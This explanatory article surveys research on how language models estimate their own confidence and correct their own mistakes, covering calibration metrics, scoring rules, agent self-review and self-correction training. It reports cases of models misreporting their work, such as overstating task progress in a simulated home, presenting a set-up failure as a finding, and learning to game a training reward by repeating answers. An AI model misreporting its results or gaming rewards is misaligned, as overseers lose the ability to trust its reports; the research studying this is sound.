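Researchers can measure a rat's confidence by how long it waits for a reward. They can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer. A model might give the same answer in all ten runs, assign the wording of that answer a probability of 60%, and give its confidence as 95% when asked.

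### Ways to measure confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own words. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the confidence. Open questions are harder, because a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Each wording may have a low probability even if the model is almost certain to name Washington. To avoid this problem, the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true", which they call P(True), as the confidence.

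Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have the opposite problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final line. The words of the answer then have a high probability even if the reasoning was a guess.

A user can also ask the model to state how sure it is as a percentage, even when the company that runs it doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. But the model produces this percentage in the same way as any other text, so the number may not match its internal probabilities or how often it is right.

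Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Suppose ten runs give "Paris" six times, "It's Paris" twice and "Lyon" twice. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.72. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 1 if they were split evenly between two cities.

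Semantic entropy can detect guessing, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the model repeats in every run. The boy with the carrying problem would have answered 3191 ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0.

Finally, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it answers and predicts whether the answer is right. Training the probe requires many answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The probe may also learn patterns that predict right answers only on the task it was trained for.

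Damani and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model they had trained to answer questions about a set of paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model should often have been unsure. It got 63% of the questions right. The table shows how well each method worked on these questions and, on average, on six other sets.

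| Source of the confidence | AUROC, same task | ECE, same task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage the model stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to predict right answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The stated percentages were useless. A model that is right 63% of the time and assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The word probabilities were just as badly calibrated, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method in the table. The probe was fairly well calibrated but barely separated the two, much like Ada, who wrote 60% for every answer. Both trained methods lost much of their calibration on other tasks.

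### How post-training affects calibration

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were usually overconfident, whereas the confidence of a much smaller network with a 1990s design matched its accuracy fairly well. The training method may explain part of this, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident in those answers.

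Their preferred remedy was *temperature scaling*, a version of Platt scaling with only one number to choose. If $z_k$ is the network's raw score for option $k$, its new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

An engineer chooses the temperature $T$ that best fits a set of examples with known answers. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. For example, $T = 2.5$ turns 95% and 5% into 76% and 24%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. On images from 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced one network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

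Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. They had a model answer many trivia questions 30 times each, marked the answers, and trained the model to predict its success from the question alone. On new trivia questions, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, they also worked well for arithmetic (0.93), but much less well for maths word problems (0.62) and completing stories (0.61). On unfamiliar tasks the model was mostly underconfident. Training on four kinds of task, including story completion, raised the AUROC for stories to 0.85.

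Most of these experiments used *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. Companies turn base models into chatbots through *post-training*, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training made its calibration much worse. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar decline in a post-trained model, and setting its temperature to 2.5 corrected most of it.

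Newer models can be much better calibrated than older ones. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on medical exam questions where it gave its answer a probability of about 96%. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. When a base model assigns probability $p$ to the text that comes next, its training penalty is $-\log p$. If it assigned too much probability to a whole class of statements, scaling that probability down would reduce its average penalty, so training tends to remove such errors. Post-training often uses other rewards, which may not have the same effect.

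Later experiments fit this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence by how often a model's answers agree in meaning, and reports good calibration even in base models with fewer than a billion parameters. It also reports that a base model and a version of it trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version further trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

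The problem persists in more recent open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-trained models in their usual chat format answered about 5 percentage points more questions correctly than the base versions, but their average ECE was 0.22, up from 0.06. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 in the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma model.

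When asked for a percentage, the post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.61. This test was unusually hard because it covered all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that was certain every option was right would have an ECE of 0.75. The models also stated percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the chat format presented an answer as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

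### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models guess like this partly because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

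$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

by answering. Without a penalty, this is simply $p$, so any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". With a penalty, guessing pays only if $p$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make a model answer only when it is more than a fraction $t$ sure, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Suppose a test has 50 questions that a model gets right 90% of the time and 50 that it gets right 30% of the time.

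| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers only the easier 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | −60 | 30 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a developer who chose between the two strategies by test score would pick the one that produces 40 wrong answers over the one that produces five. With a penalty, abstaining is the better strategy, but only if the model can tell which questions are hard. If it answered 50 questions at random, it would get 30 right and 20 wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score −30, which is worse than the zero it would get for answering nothing.

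Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in the instructions. Some school exams already subtract points for wrong answers. They show what the current scoring rewards, but did not train models under the new scoring to see how much less the models would guess. Scoring is not the only cause of wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in a base model's training text appear only once, their theory predicts it will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

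Training models to reason has not solved the problem. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models did badly on questions that have no answer. The usual reward for training such models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, as it does on most benchmarks.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule* is a way to score stated probabilities so that honesty gives the best average result. The Brier score is an example. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the average squared error is

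$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is smallest when $q = p$. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, the model could lower its average penalty by exaggerating its confidence. The average penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right show this.

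| Stated confidence | Squared error | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Damani and colleagues used this idea in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One might worry that a model could game this reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0%. It would then avoid any penalty for poor calibration. But that earns 0, while an honest model earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

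Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. Suppose a model scored 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of $-\log q$ when right and $-\log(1-q)$ when wrong, where $q$ is its stated confidence and the logarithms are natural. If its best answer had a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer and stating 60% would score −0.07 on average. Giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% would score 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

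On the questions with missing paragraphs, RLCR made Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence much more accurate than ordinary right-or-wrong training did. ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37 and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, while accuracy was almost the same (62% instead of 63%). On the six other sets of questions, AUROC was 0.68 but ECE was 0.21, so the model still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but its overall level of confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Computing $y$ in the formula also requires an outside judge who knows the right answer. A later section covers the separate problems with training a model on its own confidence, without an answer key.

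*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar training with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The table shows the results on difficult academic questions. Before training, the model got about 30% of them right.

| Training in stating confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| On similar academic questions | 0.68 | 0.05 |
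| On school maths | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| On trivia | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Training on trivia removed two thirds of the calibration error on academic questions but hardly improved discrimination. Stone and Opel's students showed the same pattern when they saw a graph of their own calibration. But training on school maths improved both measures, so some ability to recognise doubtful answers carried over from one subject to another.

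### Software agents that review their own work

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by reading files, editing code and running programs. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. A typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. Solutions count as correct if they pass a set of tests.

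For each task, another copy of the agent's model estimated the chance of success before the agent started, while it worked, and after it finished. This copy could read the code but not run it or see the test results. In one version of the final estimate, the researchers told it to look for bugs first. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
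|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after finishing | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

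After finishing their tasks, all three models overestimated their success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points, far too much to be sampling error. Their confidence was then also a poor guide to which tasks they had solved, with AUROCs close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Seeing the finished work didn't make the estimates more informative. In all three models, the estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the agent started. This difference could be chance, because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks and the intervals overlap heavily. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes the reviewer more confident, whereas a reviewer without one has to consider how difficult the task is. For example, one reviewer put the chance of success at 45% before the work began because the task needed a technical setting that was hard to find. It raised its estimate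 to 82% after seeing a neat solution, which failed.

Looking for bugs sometimes made a reviewer's estimate much better. In one task, an agent had to make a library website return an additional book identifier, and its solution was wrong. The ordinary reviewer saw that the agent had added the identifier to a list and gave the solution an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the solution a 25% chance.

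The effect of looking for bugs varied by model. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by an average of 11 points on solved tasks and 12 points on failed ones, so the model became more pessimistic without better distinguishing failed tasks from solved ones. The reductions were 8 and 16 points for Claude, and 5 and 18 for Gemini. Both models showed the hoped-for larger reduction on failed tasks, but with so few tasks neither model's difference was statistically significant.

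Platt scaling corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration better than looking for bugs did. It reduced the ECE of the ordinary final reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting reviews. But the scaled estimates were no better at separating successes from failures, as the AUROC stayed at 0.58. A low ECE doesn't require that ability, because anyone who knew the model's success rate could achieve an ECE of 0 by writing 35% for every task.

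That constant forecast would also have had a better (lower) Brier score than any of the reviews. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it would have scored 0.23, while the best review scored 0.31. For Claude, the figures are 0.20 and 0.26, and for Gemini, 0.17 and 0.51. A user who knew only how often each model succeeded would therefore have made better forecasts than the models did with access to the code.

Estimates during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, which was lower than its true success rate. But the estimates fell by similar amounts whether the agent was about to succeed or fail, so a developer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

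Confidence estimates matter most when someone uses them to decide which work needs a human check. In the ordinary reviews, the models gave 72% of failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct. Having the models look for bugs reduced that share to 45% but cost more than twice as much per task. Asking several models wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Nearly all the shared predictions were that the task would succeed, and most of those tasks failed.

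### Forecasts and hindsight in simulated homes

More recent models have the same problem in a different setting. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models control a simulated person in a home. Each model received 100 tasks, ranging from simple movements to sequences such as eating some bread and then lying down. The simulator sometimes interfered without notifying the model, for example by making the simulated person drop what they were holding.

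Before starting a task, the model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet, and afterwards it reported which ones it had met. Each time, it also stated how confident it was that the whole list was correct. These ratings therefore measure how confident the model was that its list was accurate, not how likely it was to succeed at the task, so a model that correctly reports a failure should be highly confident.

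| Model | ECE of forecast | ECE of hindsight | ECE of hindsight after recalibration | AUROC of forecast | AUROC of hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
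| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

All eight models made more accurate estimates after the task than before it, which is not surprising because they could then use information about what had happened. But their confidence also rose, and they generally remained overconfident and still overestimated how much of the task they had completed.

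Discrimination was much better than in the software experiment, possibly in part because the tasks ranged from easy to hard. A model can get a good AUROC on such a mix just by being less sure about the hard tasks, whereas the software tasks were all hard. The models were also newer, and they received new images and information after each action, while the software reviewers could not run anything. An AUROC of about 0.8 is high enough to help a person choose which reports to check first.

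The models made many of their mistakes by confusing what they had tried to do with what had happened. In one run, the agent dropped a piece of bread before eating it. The model took the agent's empty hand as evidence that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger had not changed. In another run, the agent ate an aubergine when the task called for bread, and the model was 96% sure that this was progress. After wrongly reporting progress, models usually became more confident that they would complete the task.

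Yang and colleagues recalibrated the models' confidence with a form of Platt scaling, which they fitted on some tasks and tested on others. This reduced ECE for every model, though by varying amounts. However, a low ECE is not enough on its own. When Gemini judged whether its latest action had made progress, its AUROC was only 0.53, but recalibration brought its ECE down to 0.0003 by giving every judgement almost the same confidence, close to Gemini's average accuracy.

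### Learning one's accuracy from unreliable users

In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in 20 academic subjects. All ten models that answered more than 85% of questions correctly underestimated their accuracy, while seven of the other eight overestimated theirs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 93% of the time but underestimated its accuracy by 68 points on average.

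This resembles the pattern that Moore and Healy found in people on hard and easy tests. Part of it is unavoidable, since a model that is right 95% of the time can overestimate itself by only 5 points. But that limit can't explain an underestimate of 68 points.

Yin and colleagues then tested whether feedback could correct these estimates. Each model answered 50 questions per session, and a simulated user replied to every answer. The simulated users were reliable in three subjects but might accept wrong answers in others, and some of their replies gave no clear verdict. After each session, the researchers compared several ways of using the replies to estimate the model's accuracy in each subject.

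The simplest statistical method was usually the most accurate. For 14 of the 18 models, using the overall share of positive replies as the estimate for every subject gave smaller errors than calculating a separate figure for each. This is probably because 50 questions across 20 subjects leave only two or three per subject. Like Ada, however, the overall average can't show which subjects a model is bad at.

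Wrong feedback can do a lot of damage to a model that takes it at face value. Suppose a model is right with probability $a$, and users give the wrong verdict with probability $e$. The share of positive verdicts will then be

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If 30% of the verdicts in a record are wrong, a model that is right 93% of the time appears to be right only 67% of the time, while one that is right 61% of the time appears to be right 54% of the time. The experiment showed a similar difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a record of 398 answers with correct verdicts, its estimates were off by about 1 percentage point on average. After they reversed 30% of the verdicts, the average error was 29 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much less accurate model, the average error fell from 17 points to 11.

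If the error rate is known, subtracting 0.3 from 0.67 and dividing by 0.4 recovers the original 93%, apart from rounding. A model that has only the users' replies can't do this, because 67% could come from a good model with careless users or a worse one with careful users. Verified verdicts on a few answers would help tell these cases apart.

Even an accurate record of a model's past results may not help predict whether it will get the next question right. In a smaller experiment, Yin and colleagues used a model's results on four questions per subject to predict its results on the next four. Predictions based on separate figures for each subject were better than those based on the overall average in only two of six set-ups.

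### Reporting a set-up error as a finding

Besides misjudging whether its work is right, a model can misread what its results mean. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. One task was to run a small experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

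This is a single case, and Hong and colleagues don't say how confident the model was. But it shows how a missing answer can mislead the system that caused it. The experiment correctly recorded that 22% of the runs had failed, but the data looked the same whether the models had been unable to solve the problems or had run out of room to write. Rerunning the failed cases with a higher limit would have distinguished the two explanations, but someone first had to suspect the set-up.

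## Can a language model find and fix its own mistakes?

In *self-correction*, a language model reviews and revises its own output. To do this well, it has to detect that something is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. It also has to leave correct answers unchanged.

Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right the first time. When it reviews them, it repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

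$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s.$$

The more accurate the model already is, the smaller the share of its right answers it can spoil before self-correction lowers its accuracy. If it gets 90 of 100 answers right, then fixes 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones, it gains 3 answers and loses 4.5.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured some of these steps separately, using school maths problems that three older models had got wrong.

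| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers tested | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Recognised as wrong | 82% | 10% | 57% |
| Repaired when asked to check | 27% | 29% | 17% |
| Repaired when also told which step the model itself had blamed | 15% | 13% | 27% |

Detecting errors and repairing them were largely separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku rarely recognised an error but repaired more of them than it recognised, because a model can solve a problem again correctly without noticing that its first answer was wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but repaired few. Two models did worse when reminded which step they had blamed, perhaps because they had blamed the wrong one. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% for detection. The results also don't show how many right answers the models would have changed to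 wrong ones.

Models can locate errors more easily when they write their reasoning in separate steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models reason one step at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model picked out the first faulty step, and a program restarted it from the step before. This repaired 34% more wrong answers than the same procedure with reasoning written as continuous text. The researchers used the correct answers to tell the models which solutions were wrong, so this comparison doesn't test whether models can detect their own errors. When the models had to detect errors themselves, the method matched or outperformed existing methods that rewrite the whole answer.

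### Using the answer key to decide when to stop

In 2023, several studies reported that language models could greatly improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a flaw in two of these studies. The experimenters had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped if it was right. The models therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and they got another try at every wrong answer.

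Even a program with no knowledge would improve under this rule. If it guesses among four options and picks a new one whenever the answer key shows it was wrong, it will be right 25% of the time at first, 50% after one "correction" and 75% after two.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the answer key, allowing up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After review, without the key |
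|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, self-correction lowered every score that it had raised with the key. Some of the drop came from the instructions, which told the models to find problems with their answers. With more neutral wording, GPT-4 Turbo's score on 200 school maths problems fell by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, which could be chance, but it still did not improve.

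Other comparisons had also been set up in ways that favoured self-correction. In one method, three copies of a model debate their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses. It scored 83.0% on school maths, but a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. In another study, the model had to write text that used all the words on a list, but only the review instruction made this clear. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, more than the earlier study had achieved after review. Reviewing that attempt lowered the figure to 75.1%.

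Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks just by being told to review them, and concluded that models could use reliable feedback but had trouble producing it. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Models could also correct themselves with outside help, such as the results of running their code.

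### The same mistake in two places

A model might miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. For example, when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2, but when the same sentence appeared in its own reply, it stopped writing without correcting the error.

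The test had 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school maths solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions containing real mistakes by a language model. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models with no special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models therefore often failed to correct errors in their own replies even though they had the knowledge to do so. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own.

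Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. People who write "Wait" often reconsider what they just said, so a model is likely to continue in the same way. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer in 90% of cases instead of 57%, nearly matching the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. However, every test item contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

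Tsui traces the problem to training data. The example answers that companies use to turn a base model into a chatbot usually contain no false starts. In five such datasets, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words, though reasoning texts also tend to be longer.

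To test this explanation, Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets. This reduced the model's blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples did not involve maths, yet the model corrected more errors on maths problems. It had apparently learned to reconsider what it had written, rather than learning new facts.

Tsui also found that, in two small models, the numbers a model computes while reading an error differed consistently between the two versions of the test. Shifting these numbers towards the pattern for users' errors made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely shifted the numbers in that direction, so it seems to work in another way.

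When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% blind spot therefore doesn't estimate how often models could correct their everyday mistakes. The models clearly had the knowledge needed to correct the errors they caught, but they may have lacked it for many of the others. Errors they lacked the knowledge to correct would be shared errors, which no change of format can reveal.

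### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model overlooks errors in its own reply, a user could paste the reply into a new session and ask for a review. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table uses F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

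| Kind of review | Problems reported per item | Planted errors found, out of five | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, output only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single ordinary review could be chance. The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over the single review as well. Song later excluded one run of the single reviews because its records might not have been raw model output, and the advantage was no longer significant. The fresh sessions had also come first in only one of the three runs.

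A difference in language also weakens the comparison. The model wrote its reviews in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the original ones, but a program scored both against Korean descriptions of the errors. Even the best reviews found fewer than a third of the planted errors. A new session removes the earlier conversation but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. *Verification Mirage* found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily even in fresh sessions.

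### Judging by the same standard

A model's review of its own work is hard to interpret if the model understands the task differently when it writes and when it checks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this in ten models, using questions about 491 concepts. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that the right answer became "none of the above", and then answer the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

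A model's self-checks can show high agreement and still be unreliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed and found that the more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for scores on medical exam questions. If the boy with the carrying problem marked his own sums, his marking would likewise be consistent but wrong.

Another possible reason is that some models tend to approve whatever they see, which makes them look consistent on tests where the right response is "yes". The association also became much weaker without one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Approving incomplete answers resembles the common medical mistake of giving broadly correct advice but leaving out a safety warning.

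The result comes from only ten models, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept. The measure might therefore help someone choose between models, but not decide which of a model's answers to check.

### Choosing among several attempts

A model can also write several answers and choose the best, instead of repairing one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested this on 86 problems from AIME, an American maths competition whose whole-number answers are easy to mark. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the 86 problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 41.9% of them.

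The model wrote a correct solution to 47 problems and chose a correct one for 36. Jain reports that this recovered 36% of the possible gain from writing several solutions, which implies that a single attempt would have solved about 30. The model's judgement therefore helped, but it missed most of the gain. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%.

Having a stronger model from another company choose the answer raised the success rate by 3.5 points (three problems), while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). The stronger of the two generating models also had the larger gap between the problems it could solve and those where it selected the right answer, but two models are too few to establish a trend. A majority vote did not fix the selection problem either, and it is unlikely to find a right answer that appears only once among eight attempts.

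Jain's finding agrees with an earlier study, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, in which models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a right answer.

Selecting among a model's attempts also fails when all of them are wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a method in which a model checks its attempts and uses what it finds to write new ones. On programming problems where the first five attempts had all failed, this produced a correct solution in 15.4% of cases with a Gemma model and 3.3% with a Qwen model. But across 16 combinations of model and test, the method beat ordinary selection in only nine, tied in four and did worse in three.

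### Training a model to correct itself

Most of the models in these experiments had received no special training in self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found such training difficult in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A model trained to imitate examples of successful corrections often made few or no changes to its answers.

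Rewarding the model for right second answers did not teach it to correct its mistakes. It could also earn the reward by giving a better first answer and then repeating it, and it soon learned to do that.

Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive. The model first practises improving its second answer while training holds its first answers close to what they were before. Then training rewards both answers, with a bonus of

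$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. Repairing a wrong answer earns $\alpha$, spoiling a right one costs $\alpha$, and repeating an answer earns no bonus. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths, as shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
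|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Reviewing its work lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Nearly all of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, since the share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points.

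SCoRe trained a model using only answers the model had written, checking them against an answer key or, for programming tasks, with software tests. The model learned from this outside feedback to correct its own mistakes, and could still do so on new problems without an answer key or tests.

Checking the final answer is not enough to judge a proof, because faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to produce correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. One of the paper's own models tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found the errors.

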